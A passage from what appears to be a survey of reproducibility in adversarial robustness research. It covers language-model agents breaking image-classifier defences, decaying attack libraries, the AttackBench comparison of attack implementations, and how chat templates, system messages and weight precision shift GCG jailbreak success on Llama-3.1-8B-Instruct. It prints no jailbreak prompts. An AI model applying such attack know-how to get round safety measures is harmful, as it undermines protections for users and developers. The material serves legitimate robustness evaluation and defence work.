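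An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions and 13% of the research code. The paper is inconsistent about the second figure, giving 6 of 51 (12%) in the text and 9 of 51 (18%) in a caption, but the gap is large either way. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) added newer scores.

| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Research code broken |
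|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

These scores are for older language models. The newest in the project's public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The much stronger models of late 2026 would probably break more of the research code, but there seem to be no published scores for them.

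Messy code may not explain the whole gap between the columns, because the two sets hold different defences and those in the course may be easier to break. A better test of its effect would be to tidy up the 51 research implementations and attack each one in both forms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than its predecessor on the teaching versions but better on the research code, so the two sets do not seem to test quite the same skill.

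The stage at which the agents failed is better evidence. The agent had to run the defence on an image, make the defence differentiable, attack it with one-step FGSM and then extend the attack to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a differentiable version of the defence to attack. The most common obstacle at the first stage was a defence that altered the image in ordinary Python code, which the agent could not convert into the framework's array operations. A person writing an adapter for an attack library has to do the same conversion.

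Old frameworks were another obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1. The agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors, so the defences' survival in this benchmark is not evidence that they are strong. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises from 11 of 51 to 11 of 35, or 31%.

A successful attack on the benchmark's copy of a defence does not prove that the original is broken either. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences.

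### How often other research code runs

Code often fails in other machine learning security research too, not only in work on adversarial defences. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 744 machine learning papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 (40%) came with code. The researchers spent up to an hour trying to get each release to work. Of the 298, 56% never ran, and only 20% ran and came within 5% of the published result. The rest gave different results or lacked something needed to check the claim, such as a file or a meaningful output. One repository had more than 70 files, no instructions and a main program that was commented out. The code in another printed only "DONE!", although its paper reported a performance gain.

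Security conferences have tried to improve reproducibility through artifact evaluation, in which volunteers run the code behind a paper and award badges. USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to introduce it, in 2020. The share of papers with code at the four did not rise significantly afterwards (p = 0.068), although Olszewski and colleagues noticed that evaluated code worked more often.

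Researchers now release a lot of code. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) collected 1,388 releases with source code, across all areas of security, from the same four conferences between 2023 and 2025.

A badge records that the code worked for particular people at a particular time. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to reuse 97 releases from two other conferences. All had earned the highest badge, which means independent evaluators had reproduced the paper's key claims. Mirkovic and colleagues succeeded with 43. About 12% of the 97 could not be found or lacked key parts. Among the complete ones, 27% needed hard-to-obtain resources and 22% did not run within an hour.

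Code can stop working soon after publication. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, looked at papers from 2023 to 2026 that use language models to reproduce software vulnerabilities, and tried to run the code from 18 of them. Ten ran as supplied, and one more ran after a small repair to its environment. Two others in the wider collection were on a site that hosts anonymous code for peer review. Their links worked when Chen first checked them but had expired by the time he tried to download the files.

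| Study | Releases tried | Share that worked | What counted as working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 211 | 22% | The defence ran after a few hours of effort |
| Olszewski and colleagues | 298 | 44% | The code ran after at most an hour of setup, whatever its output |
| Mirkovic and colleagues | 97, all with the top badge | 44% | The release was complete, needed no scarce resources and ran within an hour |
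| Chen | 18 | 61% | The code completed its stated task, with repairs to the environment only |

The samples and rules differ too much for the percentages to rank one field against another. Still, adversarial defences have the lowest figure, even though Carlini and colleagues allowed more time than the two larger studies of security code. One possible reason is that a defence needs a trained model as well as working code. Another is that many of the defence papers date from years when deep-learning frameworks were changing quickly.

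AI agents can take over part of the setup. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a paper, its code and a command line, and let it work through error messages in a container. The agent prepared a working environment for 28% of the releases that people had got running in Olszewski and colleagues' study.

In a much larger effort, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to use coding agents to check that year's papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Over 19 days, 1,221 people took part. They examined 2,226 papers, according to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found that at least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers and that 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. Agents can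 rerun or reimplement research at a scale that would once have taken many person-years, and some researchers now use them to rebuild published attacks from papers. The conflicting results suggest that someone still has to check what the agents produce.

### Which robustness tools still receive updates

Authors often write code for a single paper and then move on, so the code decays. Shared attack libraries ought to last longer. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) checked whether they do in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison and searched GitHub for others. They found 334 candidates and kept 17. The 317 they rejected included tutorials, collections of loose scripts and code for reproducing a single paper. This left 28 reusable tools with first commits between 2016 and 2025.

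Owotogbe and colleagues called a tool active if its main branch had at least one commit (a recorded change to the code) in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Of the 28 tools, five were active: ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and PromptBench was archived, meaning that its owner had made the repository read-only.

Most of the libraries from the previous section are in the inactive group. The table shows that a tool's popularity is a poor indicator of how well it is maintained. CleverHans has the most GitHub stars of any tool in the study, which users give to bookmark a repository or show approval.

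| Tool | GitHub stars | Contributors | Last commit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 6,402 | 108 | 2023 | Inactive |
| ART | 5,784 | 109 | 2025 | Active |
| Foolbox | 2,936 | 32 | 2024 | Inactive |
| AdvBox | 1,409 | 12 | 2022 | Inactive |
| AdverTorch | 1,363 | 16 | 2022 | Inactive |
| AutoAttack | 733 | 15 | 2023 | Inactive |

The number of tools classed as active depends on the 180-day window, which puts the cut-off at 25 July 2025. Six of the inactive tools had a commit earlier that year, so a one-year window could have classed as many as 11 tools as active. But at least half of the inactive tools had no commits in the two years before the study, so a somewhat longer window would not have changed their status.

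To estimate how long tools stay active, Owotogbe and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival. The difficulty is that nobody knows when the five active tools will stop. Leaving them out would make tools look shorter-lived than they are, and so would pretending that they all stopped on the day of the study. The Kaplan–Meier method counts an active tool as a survivor up to its current age and then removes it from the calculation:

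$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $\hat{S}(t)$ is the estimated chance that a tool is still active at age $t$. At each age $t_i$ when some tool became inactive, $n_i$ is the number of tools still in the calculation and $d_i$ is the number that became inactive.

Suppose three tools became inactive at the ages of one, three and five years, and a fourth is two years old and still active. At one year, one of the four tools becomes inactive, so the estimated share still active falls to 3/4. The calculation at three years excludes the two-year-old tool because it has not reached that age. One of the remaining two tools becomes inactive at that point, so the estimate falls to 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8.

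Owotogbe and colleagues left out PromptBench and applied the method to the other 27 tools. They estimated that a tool had a 92.44% chance of still being active at one year and a 30.42% chance at five years, with a median time to inactivity of 40.63 months (about 3.4 years). These estimates imply that a tool active after one year has about a one-in-three chance of still being active four years later.

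The paper also reports a second set of results, with 25.5% at five years and a median of 34.7 months. The two medians differ by 5.9 months, or 180 days. The first set matches the paper's definition, under which a tool becomes inactive 180 days after its last commit. The second set was probably calculated by treating tools as inactive from the last commit itself. With only 27 tools, both sets are imprecise, especially at higher ages. The search also favoured repositories with many stars, and less popular tools may well become inactive sooner.

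An inactive tool can still work. The PGD algorithm has not changed since 2017, and a correct implementation needs changes only when the software around it changes. AutoAttack has had no commits since 2023, but its settings are meant to stay fixed, and unchanged attack code makes scores from 2023 and 2026 easier to compare. Owotogbe and colleagues also point out that development may continue somewhere their rule does not cover, such as a release branch or a copy of the repository.

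Maintenance problems usually start when a framework changes. Owotogbe and colleagues searched the tools' bug reports and proposed code changes for words connected with maintenance, and found 320 that mentioned an API (the set of functions through which programs call each other) and 104 that mentioned deprecation (the phasing out of old functions). If nobody updates a tool to work with the new framework, its users have to stay on old versions. An inactive tool also gets no new attacks, so high robust accuracy measured with a library that stopped in 2022 may only mean that the model resists attacks from 2022 or earlier.

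Even an active project can be slow to fix problems. ART took an average of 173 days to resolve an issue, longer than Foolbox or CleverHans. However, it also had far more issues than the other active tools, with 903 closed.

### Why researchers still write their own code

Shared toolkits for attacks on language models also exist, such as HarmBench, which standardises attacks and scoring. Many researchers still publish new attacks in their own repositories, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. In their experience, the main reasons are "a lack of flexibility, reliability issues, and overly complex frameworks". They say that a framework that tries to cover many models can hide underlying problems, which makes it slow to learn and frustrating to use. They add that long-term maintenance is often uncertain, which gives researchers less reason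 to build on a particular framework, and that academia gives too little credit for this kind of work to justify years of upkeep.

This is the experience of one group of researchers, who did not survey anyone, but some of it fits evidence from elsewhere. The worry about maintenance looks justified for the tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied, half of which become inactive within about three and a half years. An adapter with wrong settings can still return a plausible score, which fits the complaint about hidden problems. On reliability, Beyer and colleagues found that HarmBench and another widely used implementation often fail to filter out attacks that no user could send.

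The complaint about flexibility is probably the hardest of these to answer. A toolkit's interface makes assumptions about what attacks do, and an attack may be new because it breaks them. For example, an adaptive attack may need to replace one step inside the defence. Writing a short script to do this can be much quicker than extending someone else's framework.

A separate repository saves its author time at first but leaves most of the extra work to later researchers, who have to get the code running and repeat the old experiments under their own conditions before they can compare results. Repeating those experiments can take a lot of computing. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, a common attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request, needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for each request at its default settings. They argue that inconsistent setups increase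 the total computing the field needs, even when each paper keeps its own experiments small.

### Publicly funded platforms

Public money can pay for upkeep that universities do not reward. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers Dioptra, free software for testing how attacks affect a model. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded Armory, a platform that runs attacks and defences in standard containers. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models.

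None of the three is among the 28 tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied, so the survival estimates do not apply to them. Public funding does not guarantee continued maintenance, since DARPA's research programmes run for a limited term and their software needs another sponsor afterwards. These platforms can also depend on the same libraries as other tools. Armory takes many of its attacks from ART.

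A foundation can also support shared software, as ART shows. In June 2020, IBM contributed ART to LF AI & Data, a foundation under the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source projects, and it reached the foundation's "graduated" stage in February 2022. This may help explain why ART is still active when most tools of its age are not, though it also has a large company behind it and more than 100 contributors.

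### What pinned environments, containers and model weights fix

Authors who keep their own repositories can still make their code easier to run. The simplest step is to pin the environment by listing the exact version of every package the code uses, including the packages those packages need. In Chen's sample, five releases had no dependency list where one was needed. When a list was available, installing the packages took 7 to 132 seconds. Pinning would probably have prevented many of the failures in the AutoAdvExBench collection, since the usual problem was finding a combination of packages that worked.

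A container also includes the operating system's own libraries. Docker, the most common container tool, lets authors share either a finished image or a recipe for building one. A recipe downloads its parts each time someone builds it, so it can stop working. Chen found this problem in a benchmark of 102 software vulnerabilities, each with its own Docker setup. Some recipes started from unsupported versions of Linux whose download addresses no longer worked. In three cases, he fixed this and some small script errors by changing one to three lines.

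A finished image avoids those downloads, but it takes up more space and someone has to keep hosting it. It also does not contain the graphics driver or processor, so an old image may fail on new hardware. A container also does not help if the code depends on an outside service or a dataset that has disappeared. Four of the releases in Chen's sample had problems of this kind.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is particularly important in robustness research because the published score belongs to one trained model. Retraining from the same code usually gives a slightly different model, since training involves random choices. Adversarial training is also slow, because the computer has to attack the model throughout training. If a new attack breaks a retrained copy, the original researchers can reply that the retraining went wrong. Releasing the weights lets both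 sides test the same model. Only 17% of the releases that Olszewski and colleagues examined included a trained model.

All of this mainly helps with reruns. A re-test means running a stronger attack on the preserved model, and an old environment can make this harder. A container with TensorFlow 1 will run the original experiment, but CleverHans 4 does not support that version. The tester can use an older attack library or convert the model, with the risks that conversion brings. The tester can also leave the model in its container and add a small program that accepts an image and returns the logits and gradients. A current attack library can then test the original model from outside the container, and neither has to change frameworks.

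## The same attack compared across libraries on image classifiers

Two libraries can implement the same published attack differently, even when the research code runs and the adapter has the right settings. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) measured how much this matters for 20 attacks on image classifiers, comparing the versions in six libraries and the original authors' code where it was available. Every version ran on the same models and images with the same limit on computation. Some attacks performed almost identically in every library. For others, one version fooled the models with changes close to the smallest known, while another needed much larger changes or almost never fooled them.

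The six libraries were Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, TorchAttacks, DeepRobust and Adversarial Library (AdvLib). Five of the nine models classify CIFAR-10 images, and Cinà and colleagues attacked them on the whole test set of 10,000 images. They attacked the other four, which classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, on 5,000 images. Each group has one undefended model. One of the CIFAR-10 models uses the defence by Xiao and colleagues, against which random search had been more effective than gradient-based attacks.

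The paper counts 102 implementations, with a separate entry for each distance an attack can use. There are 42 for $\ell_2$, 33 for $\ell_\infty$, 21 for $\ell_1$ (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) and 6 for $\ell_0$ (the number of values changed). Running all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models takes 510 experiments. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues left out many weaker implementations and ran 35 on four models, which adds 140 experiments. That makes 650 in all, but the paper and the AttackBench website both give a total of 815. The extra 165 have no obvious source, so the total is best left out of any argument about how thorough the benchmark is.

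### Counting passes through the model

Each attack could use up to 2,000 passes per image, counting both forward and backward passes, which is enough for 1,000 steps of PGD. A limit on steps would be less fair because some attacks run the model several times per step or use passes to find a good starting point.

To enforce the limit without editing anyone's attack code, Cinà and colleagues put a wrapper around the model:

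1. The wrapper sets its count to zero for each new image and identifies the image by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. Results from different attacks can then be matched even if the images arrive in a different order.
2. It adds one to the count whenever the attack runs the model forward or backward.
3. It keeps the altered image that fools the model with the smallest change so far.
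4. Once the count reaches 2,000, it gives the attack the correct label and a gradient of zero. The attack can carry on without crashing, but it makes no more progress.

Keeping the best image matters because some implementations return the image from their last step, even if an earlier one was better. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) had pointed out this fault in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. The wrapper corrects for it, so an affected attack can do better in AttackBench than when someone uses the library directly.

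Cinà and colleagues generally kept each library's default settings but adjusted the number of steps to fit the limit. Torchattacks' documentation lists a default of 10 steps for APGD, the version of PGD with automatic step sizes that AutoAttack uses. That default uses about 20 passes, or 1% of what AttackBench allows. For the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), they had to reduce the number of steps instead, because most versions default to 10,000 steps for each of several runs.

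PGD and APGD work within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$, while other attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model. To compare the two kinds, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack at up to ten values of $\varepsilon$ per image. Under $\ell_\infty$, the search starts at 1/255. It doubles $\varepsilon$ after a failure and halves it after a success until it has found one value that works and one that does not. It then uses the remaining tries to narrow the gap between them.

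### Security evaluation curves and optimality

The result for each image is a distance $d_j$, the size of the smallest change that the attack found. It is zero if the model already gets the image wrong. These distances give robust accuracy at every $\varepsilon$ at once:

$$\rho_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d_j > \varepsilon\big]$$

Cinà and colleagues call this a security evaluation curve. It starts at $\rho$, the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. A stronger attack makes it fall sooner, so the area under the curve is smaller.

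The area up to a limit $\varepsilon_0$ has a simple meaning:

$$A_i = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_i(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min(d_j,\varepsilon_0)$$

It is the average size of the change the attack needed, with any image it could not fool within $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$.

For comparison, Cinà and colleagues built an imaginary best attack by taking the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. Its area is $A^*$, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the point at which its curve reaches zero. An attack's local optimality on one model is

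$$\mathrm{LO}_i = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_i}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack that fools no new images within $\varepsilon_0$ leaves the curve flat, so $A_i = \rho\varepsilon_0$ and the score is 0. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1. Global optimality is the average of the local scores over the models.

Suppose a model classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly, $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, the best combined area is 0.30 and one attack's area is 0.45. Then

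$$\mathrm{LO}_i = \frac{0.9\times 1 - 0.45}{0.9\times 1 - 0.30} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

Dividing each area by 0.9 gives the average change over the images the model originally got right. This average is 0.50 for this attack and 0.33 for the combined best, so a score of 0.75 can mean that an attack needs changes 50% larger than the combined best. It does not mean that the attack fools 75% of images.

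AttackBench measures success rate with no limit on $\varepsilon$, so the rate can be very misleading on its own. In Foolbox, DeepFool, an early attack that looks for small changes, had a 100% success rate against the defence by Xiao and colleagues under $\ell_2$. Its optimality was only 0.9%, because its changes were far larger than the smallest successful ones known.

### Where libraries agree and disagree

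The table below uses results from Cinà and colleagues' appendix to compare the local optimality of several attacks, as a percentage. The target is the most heavily defended kind of CIFAR-10 model in the set, one by Wang and colleagues that combines adversarial training with data augmentation. "Failed" means the attack fooled the model on almost none of the images it had originally classified correctly, and a dash means no score is listed.

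| Attack and distance | Original | AdvLib | Foolbox | TorchAttacks | ART | CleverHans | DeepRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $\ell_\infty$ | – | – | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | – | 95.9 | 94.6 | 97.8 | 96.8 | – | 97.9 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | – | 29.4 | 86.4 | 94.9 | 93.3 | – | Failed |
| CW, $\ell_2$ | – | 94.4 | 94.4 | 84.4 | 68.8 | 95.5 | – |
| FMN, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 | – | – | – | – |
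| FMN, $\ell_2$ | 96.4 | 96.4 | 48.0 | – | – | – | – |
| APGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.4 | 98.7 | – | Failed | 63.5 | – | – |
| APGD, $\ell_2$ | 96.0 | 95.7 | – | Failed | 54.3 | – | – |
| APGD, $\ell_1$ | 97 | 96 | – | – | 3 | – | – |

FGSM has one step and hardly any settings, and its score is the same in all five libraries. Scores for PGD under $\ell_\infty$, the standard test on CIFAR-10, vary by only 3.3 points. For these attacks, switching libraries would have had little effect on the result.

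The differences are larger for more complicated attacks and less common distances. FMN, which adjusts $\varepsilon$ while it runs, scores 98.7% in Foolbox under $\ell_\infty$, the same as in the original code. Under $\ell_2$, Foolbox's version scores half as much as the original. It also scores more than 30 points lower on the undefended model, so the cause is probably how Foolbox handles $\ell_2$ or its default settings for that distance.

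No library is best for every attack. Cinà and colleagues observe that AdvLib, Foolbox and the original code supply most of the top results, but AdvLib's version of PGD under $\ell_2$ scores by far the lowest of the working versions. ART's version of that attack is close to the best, but its version of APGD does badly. Rating whole libraries as good or poor would therefore mislead anyone choosing a particular attack.

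Computation explains some of the gap for CW. The attack needs the gradient of the difference between two logits, which can be written in two ways:

$$\nabla_x(z_j - z_y) = \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$$

Both sides give the same answer, but code that follows the left side needs one backward pass per step, and code that follows the right side needs two. Each step also needs one forward pass, so a limit of 2,000 passes allows 1,000 steps of the first version and 666 of the second. Cinà and colleagues found that ART's CW uses the second version. On the model in the table, it made an average of 476 forward and 1,523 backward passes, compared with 1,000 of each in CleverHans. Without a limit on passes, ART's version would take longer but would not necessarily produce a weaker attack.

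The original code can be inefficient too. Cinà and colleagues found the same separate gradient computations in the original version of FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that looks for the smallest change. A library that copied this code exactly would also copy the extra passes.

### Five random starts in ART

In the most quoted result, APGD under $\ell_1$ has an average optimality of 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in ART across the five CIFAR-10 models. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starting points, which is 5 by default in ART and 1 in the original code and AdvLib.

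Extra starts can weaken an attack when the number of passes is limited. In an invented example, one run of an attack at a given $\varepsilon$ takes 80 passes, and the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which it fools the model on some image is 9.1/255. In units of 1/255, the search with one start fails at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and succeeds at 16. It then tries 12, 10, 9, 9.5 and 9.25, and finishes with 9.25 after 800 passes.

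With five starts, a failed run takes 400 passes. The failures at 1, 2, 4 and 8 use 1,600 of the 2,000 available passes, which leaves enough for the success at 16 but perhaps none for trying values between 8 and 16. The recorded change can then be as large as 16/255 instead of 9.25/255, and the attack gets a much lower optimality score even though each run is just as good.

In an ordinary evaluation at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ with enough computing time, ART's default of five random starts would give a tighter bound on robust accuracy than a single start, because five attempts fool every image that the first one fools and perhaps some others. *Less is more*, an analysis of the parts of AutoAttack, found that the benefit of random starts may vary with the model's architecture.

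However, restarts do not seem to explain the whole gap. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, ART's APGD scored 95.8% under $\ell_2$, only 2.1 points below the original code, but 12% under $\ell_1$. It also scored 95.7% under $\ell_2$ on a model with a different defence, so five starts do not always produce a low score.

Another possible cause is that ART's version took fewer than half as many gradient steps as the original under $\ell_1$. It averaged 822 forward and 354 backward passes, while the original averaged 775 and 755. But ART's ratio of forward to backward passes was about the same under $\ell_2$, where it did well on two models, so this cannot be the full explanation either.

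The two versions may be running different algorithms under $\ell_1$. The original score is for APGD-$\ell_1$, a variant that Croce and Hein designed for this distance. The textbook $\ell_1$ step puts the whole change into one colour value at a time. This works poorly because each value has to stay within the valid range, so APGD-$\ell_1$ changes many values at once. If ART uses a more basic $\ell_1$ step, part of the 65-point gap comes from an improvement that was never added to the library. Rerunning ART's version with a single start would show how much of the gap comes from restarts.

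### A gap of almost 60 points on ImageNet

On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% under $\ell_2$ and 97% under $\ell_\infty$, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses Croce and Hein's DLR loss.

This suspicion is reasonable, since the cross-entropy gradient can vanish when a model is very confident, but the other results do not fit it well. The same difference in defaults had little effect on CIFAR-10. Across the five models and these two distances, the original code scored higher than AdvLib in seven of the ten comparisons and never scored more than 3 points lower.

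Cross-entropy also worked well on ImageNet in other attacks. BIM, which repeats the FGSM step without a random start, uses cross-entropy and scored 97.3% under $\ell_2$ and 98% under $\ell_\infty$ in Foolbox. DDN, the top attack under $\ell_2$ at 98.6%, also uses cross-entropy. The original APGD code had the best ImageNet score under $\ell_1$, at 98%.

The paper's figures for the gap are also inconsistent. For APGD on ImageNet under $\ell_2$, its table of top attacks groups the original code with AdvLib as versions with similar results and gives 95.9% for the better one, yet the paper also reports 36.2% for the original. Either the grouping or the 36.2% figure is wrong, so the 60-point gap is weaker evidence than the $\ell_1$ result on CIFAR-10, which the figures for individual models support. If the gap is real, rerunning the original code with the DLR loss would test the proposed explanation.

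### Crashes and attacks that stop without warning

Cinà and colleagues list five errors in the code:

- The original version of BB, an attack that starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves toward the original, crashes if it cannot find such a starting point for every image in the batch.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks can look for a class that does not exist. This happens when an image in the batch has a label equal to the number of classes, which is the last class in the paper's numbering.
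- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes under $\ell_1$ because part of the code handles only $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$.
- FMN in Foolbox crashes under $\ell_0$ with an indexing error when it projects the image back into the allowed range.
- JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, has no untargeted version in ART. It can aim for a chosen wrong class but not for any wrong class.

JSMA's problem is a missing feature. The others are ordinary bugs, which a user would notice quickly because the program stops.

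Attacks that fail without an error message do more harm than those that fail with one. TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the CIFAR-10 models, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, which is almost certainly just the share of images the model already misclassified. A tester who relied on this run would have concluded that an undefended model was perfectly robust.

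Foolbox's BB shows a similar pattern. On the undefended model under $\ell_2$, it averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, with a success rate of 5.4%. It probably never got past the search for a starting point.

The published scores for these runs also don't match the formula. An attack that fools nothing new should have an optimality of 0, but TorchAttacks' APGD has 66.2% on the undefended model under $\ell_2$. FGSM, with a success rate of 98.6%, has only 45.5%. Attacks that mostly fail can therefore rank above attacks that work. The scoring code seems to treat images on which an attack fails differently from the formula, perhaps by leaving them out or giving them a smaller distance. The CW scores in the table above may be affected too, since ART's version had a success rate of 61.2% and TorchAttacks' 72.9%. ART's APGD under $\ell_1$ is less of a concern because its average success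 rate was 98.8%.

### A reference made from the attacks themselves

Optimality compares an attack with the best results found so far, and nobody knows how close those results are to the true minimum. If someone adds a better attack, every other score falls. In the worked example, suppose a new attack lowers the best area from 0.30 to 0.20 while $\varepsilon_0$ stays at 1. The old attack's score drops from 0.75 to 0.64, although its code and results are unchanged.

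The reference may be especially weak for the defence by Xiao and colleagues. AttackBench includes only gradient-based attacks, and random search had already outperformed such attacks on this defence. An attack could therefore score close to 100% on this model and still greatly overstate the model's robustness.

ImageNet scores are hard to compare with CIFAR-10 scores because only nine implementations contribute to the ImageNet reference under $\ell_2$, compared with 42 on CIFAR-10. With fewer attacks, the best result for each image is likely to be weaker, which raises every attack's score. This may partly explain why DDN scores 98.6% on ImageNet and 92.9% on CIFAR-10.

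A single image that is hard to fool can also change the scores, because $\varepsilon_0$ must be large enough for the best combined attack to fool every image. If one such image doubled $\varepsilon_0$ to 2 in the worked example and left both areas almost unchanged, the score would rise from 0.75 to 0.90. The order of the attacks on that model would stay the same, but the gaps between their scores would shrink.

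The benchmark's designers also wrote some of the attacks and libraries in it. Jérôme Rony co-developed AdvLib and the DDN attack, which came first under $\ell_2$ on both datasets. Cinà and several colleagues created σ-zero, which came first under $\ell_0$. This is no reason to dismiss the rankings, since the designers' code and results are public and the models came from other groups. But developers know their own attacks well, and an outside group might have chosen a different limit or adjusted other libraries' settings more carefully.

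Comparing versions of one attack depends less on the quality of the reference, because both versions are measured against the same one. If two versions need changes of very different sizes to fool the same model, at least one is far from the best the attack can do in that setup.

### Later releases

The benchmark has a public leaderboard that is fairly easy to update. A developer can run a new attack, submit a file of distances and pass counts, and have every score recalculated without anyone rerunning the older attacks. The website's front page lists nine models and 102 implementations, the same totals as the paper. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) repeat the earlier results, including the drop for ART's APGD, and advise practitioners to check attack code before relying on it. There seems to be no published rerun showing whether later versions of the libraries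 have closed the gaps.

*AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, has since turned the benchmark into an installable package. Every attack in it receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and a model that returns logits, which prevents some of the adapter mistakes described earlier. The package requires PyTorch, so it does not test whether an attack behaves the same way in TensorFlow or JAX.

Some versions are still hard to test. Release 1.0.9 marks DeepRobust's DeepFool as "not functional yet". DeepRobust also needs Python 3.9 and a version of SciPy older than 1.8, while the rest of AttackBenchLib runs on Python versions up to 3.12. Anyone using a newer Python has to set up a separate environment for DeepRobust or leave it out of the comparison.

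## Experiments that change one setting in a language-model test

An image classifier receives an array of pixel values, whereas a language model receives a sequence of tokens (numbered pieces of text) that several layers of software must first build. Two laboratories can therefore use the same harmful request and the same model weights but unknowingly give the model different token sequences.

All chat models continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, so a chat template has to turn a conversation into one sequence, with control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Two models built on the same base model can need different control tokens, and the wrong ones make a model perform much worse. If a programmer formats a conversation as text and tokenises it afterwards, the tokeniser may add a second copy of a control token. If the marker that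 opens the model's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

A template can also add text that the tester didn't write. Many chat models accept a system message, which gives general instructions before the conversation starts, and some templates supply a default one. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a function that lets a template insert the current date, so the same test can have different inputs on different days.

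Other settings affect what the model does with its input. Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each weight or calculation. The decoding method is the rule for choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random. In sampling, a setting called "temperature" controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. Batching means running several requests together to save time.

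Changing one option can also change another. According to *Chat Templates*, a guide to the shared language-model testing tool lm-evaluation-harness, turning on the chat template removes the space that the tool normally puts before the answer. Any difference between scores with and without the template therefore reflects both changes.

### Six versions of one test

Beyer and colleagues measured how much such settings matter for one attack, GCG, on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GCG needs access to the model's weights and gradients. They ran the attack for 250 steps on each of the first 100 prompts from HarmBench and counted an attempt as a success if the model gave a harmful response at any step.

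The reference setup used the chat template that Meta recommends, a system message, weights in the 16-bit BF16 format, and a strict filter against token sequences that no user could send. Each other setup changed one of these settings. The last column of the table shows the 95% interval for 100 prompts, calculated with a formula explained below.

| Change from the reference setup | ASR | 95% interval |
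|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 68–85% |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% | 76–91% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a common version of the attack | 78% | 69–86% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% | 63–81% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% | 61–80% |
| No system message | 47% | 37–57% |

A careful researcher might make any of these choices, and with a system message the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71% to 85%. The two extremes differ in both template and precision, so no single change produced the 14-point range. Changing only the template raised the ASR by 8 points, and changing only the precision lowered it by 6.

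Removing the system message had a much larger effect, lowering the ASR by 30 points and making the model look more robust. A drop is not the obvious result, since many system messages include instructions to behave safely. Beyer and colleagues do not explain it, but they advise testers to include a system message where the developer's instructions call for one.

Later papers still handle system messages differently, even for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) tested the model without adding a system message, so the template's default one may have stayed in place. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gave it a long system message telling it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, but gave Gemma none because Gemma's template has no place for one. Any comparison between Llama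 and Gemma in that study therefore also compares a model that had safety instructions with one that didn't.

### Which differences exceed sampling noise

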